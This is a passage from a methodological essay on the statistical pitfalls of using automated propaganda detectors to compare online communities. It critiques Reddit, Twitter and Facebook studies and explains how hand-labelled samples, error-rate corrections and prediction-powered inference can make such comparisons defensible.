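| By-election | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Flood | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The comparison should be made event by event. For the budget, the two opinion pieces average 0.525, which is 0.325 above the report. The average of these differences over all six events is 0.26. With s for their standard deviation and n for the number of events, the 95% interval is

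average difference ± t × s / √n

where t is 2.57 for six events. Here s is 0.10, so the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.36. Even this small test would show that the detector gives opinion pieces higher scores than reports.

The right-wing pieces score 0.08 higher than the left-wing ones on average, but the interval, −0.04 to 0.21, includes zero, so the gap would not establish a political skew. The user would need more events. If the gap remained, the next step would be to swap the names of parties and politicians within each piece and score it again.

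Someone who hasn't seen the scores should also judge which opinion pieces are manipulative, using a definition chosen in advance. Without these judgments, the test can show that the detector responds to genre, but not how many of its flags are wrong. If the detector scores chunks of tweets, the user should compare whole chunks of news with whole chunks of opinion.

The result matters most to users who average the scores. If opinion alone adds 0.26 to a post's score, a forum where 60% of posts are opinion will average about 0.10 higher than one where 20% are, even if neither contains manipulation.

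## What have studies of whole communities concluded from these scores?

Several research teams have compared forums, groups of Twitter users and news pages by community score, which is a summary, such as a mean or median, of the propaganda scores of a group's users or posts. One team concluded that forums for less popular political parties share more propaganda. Another concluded that a group of British tactical voters was harmful. Few teams checked how often their detector was right on the texts they compared.

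### Six political forums on Reddit

Balalau and Horincar studied six Reddit forums across all of 2019. For both the United States and Britain, they chose a general political forum and one for supporters of each main party. Users of these forums mostly post links to news articles. The researchers downloaded the linked articles, dropped those with fewer than 200 words, and scored each remaining article by the share of its sentences that a detector flagged. A forum's score is the median of its articles' scores, so it mainly describes what users linked to rather than what they wrote.

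Balalau and Horincar trained the detector on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, leaving out five techniques that the classifiers never recognised in testing. They compared five classifiers, whose F1 on single sentences ranged from 50% to 61%, but don't say which one produced the propaganda scores.

The last two columns of the table show how many articles came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as left, right or questionable, rather than center, left-center or right-center. One column covers the quarter of each forum's articles with the lowest scores, and the other covers the quarter with the highest.

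| Forum | Submissions | Median score | Such outlets, lowest quarter | Such outlets, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 8,200 | 0.307 | 62% | 74% |
| Democrats | 9,800 | 0.250 | 29% | 43% |
| Politics (US) | 317,000 | 0.222 | 27% | 49% |
| LabourUK | 7,000 | 0.257 | 5% | 13% |
| Tories | 1,100 | 0.217 | 13% | 34% |
| UKPolitics | 42,000 | 0.214 | 7% | 23% |

The differences between the American forums are statistically significant, but the difference between Tories and UKPolitics is not. The gap between Republican and Democrats is about two flagged sentences in a 40-sentence article.

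Balalau and Horincar suggest that supporters of the less popular party use more propaganda, because the right-wing forum scored higher in one country and the left-wing forum in the other. Two countries are very little evidence for this, since tossing a coin for each country to pick the higher-scoring forum would fit the explanation one time in four. The explanation also depends on the measure of popularity. The Republicans held the White House in 2019, so the researchers use the popular vote and surveys of party identification to count them as less popular.

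One study concludes that minority "parties" might tend to use more propaganda. But news outlets wrote the scored articles and forum users picked them, and some of those users may not support the party. For example, 23% of users on Tories also posted on LabourUK.

### Outlets, topics and comments

In every forum, the highest-scoring articles came more often from partisan or questionable outlets. Balalau and Horincar infer that political bias often translates into propaganda techniques. That may be true, but such outlets probably also publish more opinion pieces, which detectors tend to flag. The outlet ratings and propaganda scores also overlap, because Media Bias/Fact Check considers "bias by labeling" when it rates an outlet, and the detector flags name calling.

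The mix of outlets could explain much of the gap between the forums. Even among the lowest-scoring articles on the Republican forum, 62% came from partisan or questionable outlets, about twice the share on the Democrats forum. Comparing articles from the same outlet on both forums would show whether anything else contributes to the gap.

Balalau and Horincar tested whether the detector had merely learned topics. They listed the words most typical of each technique in the training data, which included "hillary", "muslim" and "assange", and replaced them with a placeholder in the test articles. BERT's F1 fell from 55.1% to 52.5% with ten words per technique masked, and to 53.1% with twenty. They conclude that the detector had learned the language of propaganda.

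The test shows that BERT didn't depend on a handful of names, but it can't rule out that BERT relied on many weaker clues, like those still available to Verma's fake news classifier after its most important words were removed. The masked articles also came from the original corpus, not from Reddit.

Another reason to check the scores of the Reddit articles is that the median article on Politics scored 0.222, close to the 24% or so of sentences that the best of the five classifiers flags in its own test set. That test set belongs to a corpus drawn mainly from propaganda outlets, but only 1% to 3% of the articles in the lowest and highest quarters on Politics came from questionable outlets. Either ordinary political journalism uses nearly as much of this rhetoric as propaganda sites do, or the detector wrongly flags more sentences in it. Balalau and Horincar report no human labels for the linked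 articles or for users' comments, so we can't tell which from their study.

On all six forums except Tories, the highest-scoring quarter of articles received more comments than the lowest-scoring quarter. Users' comments with many upvotes or many downvotes had higher average propaganda scores, except on Republican and Tories. Divisive subjects could produce both results, since an article about immigration will probably contain more emotive words than one about pension rules and start more arguments. Comments are also hard to score this way, because a one-sentence comment can only get 0 or 1.

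Balalau and Horincar acknowledge the "imprecision" of automatic labels and make no definitive claims about which techniques each country prefers, because F1 for naming techniques was only about 30%. They compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters partly to reduce the effect of errors. This works for random errors, but if the detector systematically overrates opinion, the highest quarter will contain more opinion.

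### Seven communities in a British election

Hristakieva and colleagues wanted to identify harmful groups of Twitter users in the 2019 general election. They reasoned that coordination implies a shared intent and propaganda implies an aim to mislead, so a group that shows both is suspect.

Hristakieva and colleagues used the data from *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020), 11 million tweets from the month before the vote. They kept the 1% of users who retweeted most. These 10,782 users had posted 39% of the tweets. The researchers measured how similar two users were by the tweets both had retweeted, giving obscure tweets more weight than viral ones. An algorithm then sorted nearly all the users into seven communities.

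The researchers calculated each user's coordination score by removing the links between users, starting with the weakest. A user who stayed connected until the end scored 1, and one who was disconnected immediately scored 0.

Users can have a high coordination score without having agreed on a plan. Nizzoli and colleagues define coordination as a "latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity" between users and stress that genuine activists are often coordinated. Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) reused the data in *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* and found Jeremy Corbyn, the Conservative Party and BBC News among the accounts with above-median coordination. They removed these and nine other official accounts as false positives.

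Hristakieva and colleagues ran Proppy on article-length chunks of each user's tweets and averaged the scores by community. They then repeated the calculation using only users whose coordination score was above a threshold, which they raised in steps. The resulting curve for each community shows whether its more coordinated members use more propaganda. The two score columns in the table are calculated from the changes they report.

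| Community | Users | Score, all users | Score, coordination of 0.9 or more | Correlation of propaganda and coordination | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour supporters | 5,213 | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.193 | Neither |
| Conservative supporters | 2,279 | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.754 | Neither |
| Tactical voters | 2,258 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.813 | Harmful |
| Scottish National Party supporters | 491 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.404 | Neither |
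| Pension campaigners | 296 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.899 | Harmless |
| Group attacking Labour | 107 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.742 | Harmful |
| Loan tax protesters | 101 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.562 | Harmless |

The group attacking Labour accused the party and Corbyn of antisemitism. Its score rises by 0.026, or 10%. The loan tax protesters' score rises by 21%, and their correlation is also statistically significant at the 1% level, but the researchers treat it as not meaningful. They had good reason to call the protesters harmless, since the group has by far the lowest score. But this means they judged the protesters by the level of their score and the group attacking Labour by the rise in its score. The level of that group's score is no different from that of the ordinary Conservative supporters.

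### From chunks to users to communities

The researchers first combined the scores of each user's chunks into one value, trying the median, a majority vote and the maximum. They then combined these values across users, trying the mean, the median and a ratio, presumably the share of users classed as propagandistic.

The maximum is a poor choice for users who tweet a lot. If Proppy wrongly flags 10% of harmless chunks, a harmless user with two chunks has a 19% chance of at least one flag, and one with twenty chunks has an 88% chance. The median avoids this problem, but it gives a low score to a user who posts propaganda a third of the time.

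The second step can change which community looks worse. Here are two invented communities of five users.

| Users' scores | Mean | Median | Share of users above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |

The second community has the higher mean and median, but only the first has a propagandist. If that user writes 80% of the first community's tweets, the average tweet there scores 0.74. Averaging over users describes the typical member, while averaging over posts describes what a reader of the community sees. Balalau and Horincar took the median over articles, so a person who posted a hundred links counted a hundred times.

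Hristakieva and colleagues chose the median for each user and the mean for each community. They seem to have used Proppy's yes-or-no label for each chunk, not its score. Taking each user's maximum and then either the mean or the ratio gives identical results on the test described below, which would be an odd coincidence with graded scores. If they did use the labels, the tactical voters' 0.28 means that Proppy flagged most of the chunks for roughly 28% of those voters.

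On this reading, the evidence for the conclusion about the group attacking Labour looks weak. The group has 107 members, so a rise of 0.026 among its most coordinated users means fewer than three more flagged people than expected from the group's overall average.

### Choosing the measure that separates communities best

The various summaries, applied to either tweets or shared articles, gave two dozen possible measures. To choose one, Hristakieva and colleagues calculated what they call informativeness:

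I = (1 − r̄) / 2

Here r̄ is the average correlation between the curves of every pair of communities. If all the curves rise and fall together, r̄ is 1 and I is 0. The more they move in opposite directions, the higher I gets. The winning measure had an I of 0.549, and the lowest measure listed had 0.421.

This formula contains no information about whether Proppy labelled any tweet correctly. Unrelated curves have an average correlation near 0, so a random number generator would get about 0.5 and rank around eleventh of the 24 measures. The winner's 0.549 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.10. (It could not have been much better, since the average correlation among seven curves can't fall below −1/6, which limits I to 0.583.)

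Informativeness also does not depend on the level of the curves. Suppose one community's curve rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8. The large difference between them is useful information, but the curves are perfectly correlated, so I is 0. The formula gives higher values to measures under which propaganda rises with coordination in some communities and falls in others. That pattern is also the study's main finding, so choosing measures by this formula may have exaggerated it.

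Still, the choice probably mattered little, because the researchers report similar trends under most of the measures, with the tactical voters and the group attacking Labour consistently among the highest scorers. Some of these measures used news articles, which Proppy was built for, though there was less than one distinct article per user. But every measure relies on Proppy, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error that Proppy makes throughout. The manual check of Proppy's labels was reported without figures, so it doesn't settle this either.

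### Why the correlations look so strong

The correlation of 0.813 for the 2,258 tactical voters is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests, since it was calculated from points on the curve rather than from individual users. The reported significance levels are consistent with about 20 points per community. The points also share users, because everyone with a coordination score of 0.9 is included in the averages for 0.8, 0.7 and every lower threshold.

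An invented example shows the effect of this. Ten users have coordination scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The most coordinated user has a propaganda score of 0.4, and the other nine have 0.2. The average propaganda score is 0.22 for all ten users, 0.23 for the six with coordination of at least 0.5, 0.30 for the top two and 0.40 for the top one. There are ten such averages, one for each coordination threshold, and their correlation with the threshold is 0.81. The usual test gives a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 1% of the time. But one user causes the whole rise, and correlating the ten users' own scores gives 0.52, with a p-value of about 0.12.

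One person could not have this much influence on the tactical voters' curve, but its right-hand end is based on far fewer people than its left. The p-values also depend on the number of thresholds, which is arbitrary. With 100 thresholds instead of 20, a correlation of 0.26 would be significant at the 1% level, even with the same tweets. Correlating propaganda and coordination across individual users, as Loru and colleagues did for toxicity, would avoid both problems.

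### Were the tactical voters harmful?

Hristakieva and colleagues looked for support in two other kinds of data. The first was scores from Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is. Among both the tactical voters and the group attacking Labour, estimated automation rose along with propaganda as coordination increased (correlations of 0.836 and 0.762). They take this as confirmation that the most coordinated users were inauthentic.

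But automation also rose with coordination among the pension campaigners. Their correlation was negative (−0.961) only because their propaganda score fell. The researchers suggest that these campaigners may have used automation to boost their campaign, and the tactical voters could have done the same. The researchers acknowledge that bot detectors have limitations. People who retweet all day may look automated even if they are not.

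The second kind of data was the list of accounts Twitter had suspended. The tactical voters had the largest share of suspended accounts, and their suspensions correlated closely with their propaganda curve (0.844). This is the best independent evidence against them. Suspensions don't support the same conclusion about the group attacking Labour, where the correlation was −0.218. The strongest correlation, 0.925, was for the Labour supporters, whom the researchers call neither harmful nor harmless. The researchers don't report why Twitter suspended the accounts, which could have been for spam or abuse that involved no propaganda. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that suspensions can reveal harm only in retrospect. All these correlations use the same overlapping groups of users, so their p-values are also too small.

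Loru and colleagues provide a partial cross-check using Perspective, a program that estimates whether readers would find a comment toxic. They scored each user by the average toxicity of their most toxic 10% of tweets and retweets. Among the coordinated tactical voters, those with higher coordination scores were slightly less toxic (a correlation of −0.21). However, these users mostly retweeted, and Proppy scored only original tweets. In original tweets, coordinated users from all communities combined were slightly more toxic than other users (0.52 against 0.49). So the most coordinated tactical voters may well have written more toxic tweets than the rest, even if they mostly retweeted less toxic ones.

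Proppy flagged attacks on Boris Johnson, which suggests that an angrier tone alone could explain a rising score. Hristakieva and colleagues write that their method highlighted "aggressive communities as harmful". To establish harm, they would need to know whether the users deceived anyone, for instance with fake accounts or false claims. Tactical voting campaigns openly ask people to coordinate, so coordination is expected there. Whether the accusations of antisemitism were harmful depends largely on whether they were true, which neither score measures.

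The researchers had no reliable labels for harmful and harmless communities and left obtaining them to future work, so they checked whether the verdicts fit what was already known about each group. Activists for women's pensions do seem harmless, but someone who knew only the groups' causes might have guessed the same verdicts without any scores. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) nevertheless cites the combination of coordination and propaganda as a way to identify harmful communities. It also notes that attempts to tell harmful coordination from harmless coordination have had only limited success.

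### Sponsored news on Facebook

In *Weaponizing the Wall*, Singh, Chauhan and colleagues compared sponsored and ordinary posts by news pages between August 2020 and January 2021. They treated a post as sponsored if it linked to the same address as a Facebook advertisement, which gave them 72,113 sponsored posts out of 12.5 million in English. They counted a post as propaganda if the detector flagged at least one sentence, which it did for about 19% of sponsored posts and 16% of the others.

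Singh and colleagues, unlike the Reddit and election researchers, report how well the classifier performed on their own texts. They labelled 100 random posts by hand and found a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.59. These figures and the overall share of posts flagged are consistent with the sample containing 22 propaganda posts and the classifier flagging 17 posts, 13 of them correctly. If so, the true precision could be between about 0.53 and 0.90, because so few posts were flagged.

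The sample also provides almost no information about sponsored posts, which make up 0.6% of the collection. A random hundred posts most likely contained none, so if the detector wrongly flags advertising language more often than other text, this check would not have shown it.

The difference of three percentage points is highly statistically significant because there are so many posts, but it may arise only because sponsored posts are longer. If each sentence had the same 8.4% chance of being flagged, 16% of two-sentence posts would be flagged, and 19% of posts averaging about 2.4 sentences. Singh and colleagues don't compare the lengths of the two groups.

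They also found that propaganda peaked around the presidential election and the attack on the Capitol, and that flagged posts got more engagement on all but far-right pages. They interpret the election peak as a sign that news pages prefer to use propaganda at pivotal moments, but alarming events can also raise the scores of ordinary reporting.

Singh and colleagues cite the masking test from Balalau and Horincar's Reddit study as reassurance that their own detector doesn't depend on topics. But Balalau and Horincar ran that test on BERT, not on the model Singh and colleagues used.

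### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spotting Persuasion* how much it can matter to test a detector on the kind of text it will score. They labelled 658 sentences from Facebook advertisements in the 2022 Australian election by hand as persuasive or neutral. A detector trained on news articles was right on 59% of the test sentences, compared with 56% for always answering "persuasive". After training on 493 sentences from the advertisements, the same kind of model was right on 82%.

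They then used the retrained detector to compare 26,419 "high persuasion" advertisements, in which it flagged more than 80% of sentences, with 7,216 in which it flagged 20% or fewer. This grouping is rough even if the detector is 82% accurate. A four-sentence advertisement counts as high persuasion only if all four sentences are flagged. If all four are persuasive, the chance of that is only 46%, assuming errors are independent and equally common for persuasive and non-persuasive sentences.

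The high-persuasion advertisements had 46% more impressions, but their sponsors also spent 48% more on them. Impressions per dollar were almost the same in both groups, at about 65, so the extra impressions are not good evidence that persuasive language reaches more people.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* compares 4,662 communities of AI agents using labels from GPT-4o-mini. Two experts labelled 800 of the platform's posts, half for politics and half for propaganda. On propaganda, the model's labels matched each expert's (kappa of 0.64 and 0.67) about as closely as the experts' labels matched each other (0.66). This is a much better check than most of these studies have, though the paper doesn't report precision or recall.

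The results depend heavily on whether one counts posts or calculates shares. The largest community, called general, produced 56% of all political propaganda on the platform, but only 0.9% of its posts were political propaganda. The model labelled all 38 posts in a community called pioneers as political propaganda, and 68% of those in one called gotv, a common abbreviation of "get out the vote". A sample of 800 posts from the whole platform probably includes few or none from communities this small, so their percentages are effectively unchecked. Ten agents wrote 24% of the political propaganda, so a community's score may reflect the posts of one or two prolific members.

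Some recent comparisons also show that the kind of text can strongly affect the results. Faye and colleagues found more loaded language, repetition and exaggeration in articles from pro-Russian propaganda sites than in mainstream news. But an automatic classifier labeled more than 90% of the propaganda articles as opinion or satire, so the comparison partly measures the difference between commentary and reporting.

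Subject matter can have a similar effect. In the British election data, the articles that tactical voters shared about politics in general became more propagandistic as coordination rose, while those about policy proposals became less so. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), which covers 408,464 episodes from six American outlets, measures partisanship instead of propaganda and separates the effect of which topics an outlet covers from the effect of how it covers them. Broadcast stations were more neutral than cable channels partly because they covered each topic in a less partisan way, and partly because they spent more time on topics such as crime, which all the outlets cover with less partisanship. Balalau and Horincar didn't separate these effects in their forums' scores, so some of the gap between the Republican and Democrats forums could come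 from what their users like to read about.

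## When can a difference between two communities be believed?

A gap between two communities' scores can come from a real difference in propaganda or from the detector's mistakes. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the detector errs in each community.

### Flagged share and true share

Suppose a detector labels every post in a community as propaganda or not. The true share of propaganda is p, and the share of posts that the detector flags is q. The flagged posts are the propaganda it finds plus the other posts it flags by mistake:

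q = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

In each of two hypothetical forums, 5% of posts are propaganda and the detector finds 80% of them. The detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in the news forum, where users mostly post reports, and 20% in the debate forum, where they mostly post opinion.

News forum: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

Debate forum: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23%

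The debate forum seems to have 2.6 times as much propaganda, although the true shares are identical. Even with a million posts from each forum, the gap would still be about 14 points, and it would be highly statistically significant.

Unequal error rates can also reverse a real difference. If 10% of the news forum's posts were propaganda, its flagged share would rise to 12.5%. That would still be far below the debate forum's flagged share, even though the news forum's true share would be twice as high.

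Equal error rates do less damage. Subtracting one community's formula from the other's gives

q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (recall − false positive rate)

If a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both communities, a real gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3.75, but the community with more propaganda still has the higher measured share. Ratios are distorted more. True shares of 5% and 10% would appear as 8.75% and 12.5%, so "twice as much" becomes "1.4 times as much". *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, also derives that false positives cancel out of a difference but not out of a ratio, which they distort most when the thing being counted is rare.

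When propaganda is rare, the false positive rate also affects the flagged share far more than recall does. At a true share of 5%, raising the false positive rate by one point raises the flagged share by 0.95 points, while raising recall by one point adds only 0.05. Halving the detector's recall in the news forum would lower the flagged share only from 8.75% to 6.75%. A researcher who compares such communities should therefore worry most about how often the detector flags harmless posts.

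### Correcting the flagged share

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true share:

p = (q − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The table shows its results for the two forums, first with each forum's own false positive rate and then with the average of the two rates, 12.5%.

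| | News forum | Debate forum |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged share | 8.75% | 23% |
| Corrected with the forum's own rate | 5% | 5% |
| Corrected with the average rate | −5.6% | 15.6% |

Correcting with the average rate makes things worse, widening the gap from 14 points to 21. The correction assumes that errors are equal in both forums, which would shrink the gap, so it stretches the gap to compensate. Applying the error rates from a detector's original paper to both forums would have the same effect. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates error rates separately in each group, and uses common rates only where the errors can be assumed not to depend on the group.

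The negative share is a useful warning because, as Edwards and colleagues explain, no true share could have produced the observed result with those error rates. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. This is reasonable if chance alone pushed the estimate slightly below zero, but in the example it would make the news forum look free of propaganda and hide the sign that the error rate was wrong.

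Even the right correction can leave a lot of uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos criticise the usual version of the correction in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020) because it treats the error rates as exactly known.

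The debate forum's estimate is just as fragile. If the false positive rate there were 15% instead of 20%, the corrected share would be 12.3%. If it were 22%, the share would be 1.7%. When the rate is uncertain, a researcher can at least report the result for a range of rates. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault alarms in industrial machines, does this separately for easy and hard cases. It assumes human reviewers wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of easy cases and 15% to 30% of hard ones. A researcher could likewise use separate ranges for news reports and opinion pieces.

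### How small an error would explain the Reddit gaps?

Balalau and Horincar found a median propaganda score of 0.307 on the Republican forum and 0.250 on the Democrats forum. On its test data, the best of their five classifiers flagged 62% of the sentences that contained a propaganda technique and about 13% of those that didn't. Applying the formula to the medians means treating them as the shares of sentences flagged in typical articles, which is only roughly right.

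If the error rates were the same on both forums, the true shares would be about 37% and 25%, and the real gap would be twice the measured one. But if the true share was 25% on both, a false positive rate of 20% on the Republican forum instead of 13% would produce the entire measured gap. A difference of about five points in the false positive rate would be enough to produce the smaller gap between LabourUK and Tories.

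False positive rates can differ by much more. In *Council of LLMs*, GPT-4o's false positive rate was 45% on news sentences and 20% on posts on X. More of the links on the Republican forum led to partisan outlets, which probably publish more opinion, so the false positive rate is quite likely higher there. The medians are therefore weak evidence of a difference in propaganda, though the difference may be real.

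The corrected levels are even less certain than the gap, because Balalau and Horincar don't say which classifier they used. Going by the published figures, RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 7% of clean sentences and XLNet about 17%. Depending on the classifier, the Republican median corresponds to a true share between 33% and 68%.

Checking this would not take much work. With about 440 clean sentences from each forum, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 13% and 20%. In practice, the researcher would need somewhat more sentences, because those from the same article tend to be alike. Even this rough calculation is impossible for the seven communities in the British election, because nobody has measured Proppy's error rates on chunks of tweets.

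### A hand-labelled sample from each community

A defensible comparison starts with people labelling a random sample of texts from each community. Checking only the flagged texts would show the detector's precision but not how much propaganda it missed. A sample from just one community, or from the detector's training data, can't show whether the error rates differ between the two communities.

The people who label the texts shouldn't know which community each text came from. A researcher can mix the samples and remove forum names, usernames and links. Party names are harder to remove without changing a text's meaning, and they can affect labels too. In the party-name experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders when statements carried the Austrian Social Democrats' name (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68), but much less well when the same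 statements carried the far-right Freedom Party's name (0.37).

The size of the sample depends mostly on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of texts needed from each community is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For true shares of 5% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 posts from each community. At half a minute per post, an annotator could label all 860 in about seven hours. Telling 5% from 7% would take about 2,200 posts from each.

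These numbers are for comparing the human labels directly, without a detector. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, recommend trying this first. If a few hundred human labels are enough to answer the question, the detector is unnecessary. Otherwise, the researcher can use the same labels to measure and correct the detector's errors.

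The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, but posts by the same user usually resemble each other. If the sample contains five posts per user and the labels of two posts by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the sample must be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, or about 950 posts from each community. Sampling more users, with fewer posts from each, avoids most of this increase.

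Clustering affects the flagged shares too. A forum with 100,000 posts may have only 500 active users, and one of them may have written a tenth of the posts. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling users instead of posts. The researcher draws 500 users at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, keeps all the posts of each user drawn, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples scientific papers instead of users. Each of its 10,000 rounds also draws new values for the classifier's recall and false positive rate, so the interval includes the uncertainty about those rates.

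### Comparing like with like

The difference between the news forum and the debate forum could come entirely from genre. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless reports and 26% of harmless opinion pieces on both forums, and 5% of the posts in each genre are propaganda.

| | News forum | Debate forum |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion as a share of posts | 12.5% | 75% |
| Reports flagged | 5.9% | 5.9% |
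| Opinion pieces flagged | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| All posts flagged | 8.75% | 23% |

Comparing reports with reports and opinion with opinion makes the gap disappear. A comparison can also match topics, for example by comparing only the posts about immigration on each forum.

Matching texts by genre can also hide a real difference. If propaganda is more common in opinion pieces than in reports, a forum with more opinion pieces will contain a larger share of it, even if the two forums have equal shares within each genre. Researchers should therefore report both the overall comparison and the matched one. They also still need human labels, because the detector may make different mistakes on the same genre in different forums, for example if one forum's opinion pieces are angrier or quote opponents more often.

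### Combining human labels with a detector's output

Statisticians have developed several ways to combine a small set of human labels with a detector's output on the whole collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the average error on the human-labelled texts and subtract it:

estimated share = share flagged in the whole collection − average of (flag − human label) in the sample

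A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, and likewise for the human labels. Suppose the debate forum has 100,000 posts, of which the detector flags 23%. In a random sample of 600, it flags 138 posts, while people label 30 as propaganda. The average error is (138 − 30) / 600, or 18%, so the estimate is 23% − 18% = 5%. Nobody has to know the recall or the false positive rate. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (flag − label) / n + variance of flags / N)

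where n is the number of human-labelled posts and N the number of all the others.

This interval is valid however bad the detector is, but it isn't always narrow. In the debate forum it is ±3.3 points, while the 600 human labels alone give ±1.7, because the detector makes so many mistakes that its output adds more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) improves on the method by choosing how much weight the detector's output gets, from none to full. With the best weight and a large sample, the detector never makes the interval wider than human labels alone would. But it doesn't help much here, reducing the number of human labels needed for a given precision by about 10% in the debate forum and a third in the news forum.

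Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide a version for medians, which would suit the Reddit study. People would label every sentence in a random sample of articles from each forum. The method would then compare how many of these articles fall below a given score when scored from the human labels and when scored by the detector.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a related method called design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a corrected label:

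corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the researcher picked the text for labelling. The prediction comes from a model that learns from other human-labelled texts how the detector's output relates to the human labels. Suppose the prediction for a post is 0.2 and π is 0.01. The post's corrected label is 0.2 if nobody labelled it, 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.01 = 80.2 if a person labelled it propaganda, and 0.2 − 0.2 / 0.01 = −19.8 if a person labelled it harmless. These values make no sense for a single post, but each labelled post stands for a hundred similar ones, so the average over the whole collection is right. Researchers can then use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression that compares communities while holding topic and length constant.

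The method allows a more efficient sample, because π can differ between texts as long as it is known and never zero. In the debate forum, a researcher could label 300 flagged and 300 unflagged posts and get an estimate about as precise as one from 940 posts chosen completely at random. Labelling only flagged posts would not work, since π would be zero for the rest.

Egami and colleagues show why some correction is needed. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used a language model to estimate the share of misinformation in 500 texts. The model labeled 78% of the texts correctly, but its estimate of the share was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, design-based supervised learning removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels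 alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model labeled only 57% of texts correctly, the corresponding errors were 4.9 and 5.0, so adding the model's labels barely reduced the error.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead use a method they call maximum likelihood adjustment. They model how the chance of a flag depends on a text's true label and on other variables, such as its community or length, and fit this model together with the researcher's main regression. In a simulation with a 73% accurate classifier whose errors were related to one of the variables being studied, it was the only correction tested that came closer to the truth as the data grew. It was much better than human labels alone only when the collection was large. Unlike design-based supervised learning, it also requires the researcher to specify correctly what the errors depend on.

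TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that classified texts automatically and found that 85% reported measures such as precision and recall, but only one made any such correction. A classifier that scores well on these measures can still need correction. The toxicity classifier Perspective was right on 92% of 448,000 news comments, but it too often flagged comments in which people mentioned their race or ethnicity. Its labels produced a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity that human labels did not show.

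All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators are quicker to see propaganda in one side's posts, the correction will reproduce their bias. Having people with different politics label the same texts would at least reveal the problem.

### Trying other thresholds and detectors

A researcher should also check whether the gap persists at a different threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the detector's recall from 80% to 50% and its false positive rate from 5% to 1% in the news forum and from 20% to 4% in the debate forum. The detector then flags 3.45% of the news forum and 6.3% of the debate forum, and the gap falls from 14 points to 3. If the gap had come from a real difference in propaganda, and the detector had the news forum's error rates on both forums, the gap would have shrunk by only about a third. A gap that nearly vanishes at a stricter threshold is therefore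 suspicious, though it could also mean that one forum has more mild propaganda.

Using several detectors helps most when they were built differently, for example one trained on outlet labels, one trained on propaganda techniques, and one that is a prompted language model. Detectors trained on the same corpus are likely to share its errors.

Language models make it easy to try many detectors and pick the one with the most interesting result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions about differences between groups of texts. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, each with human labels and with labels from 18 language models. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

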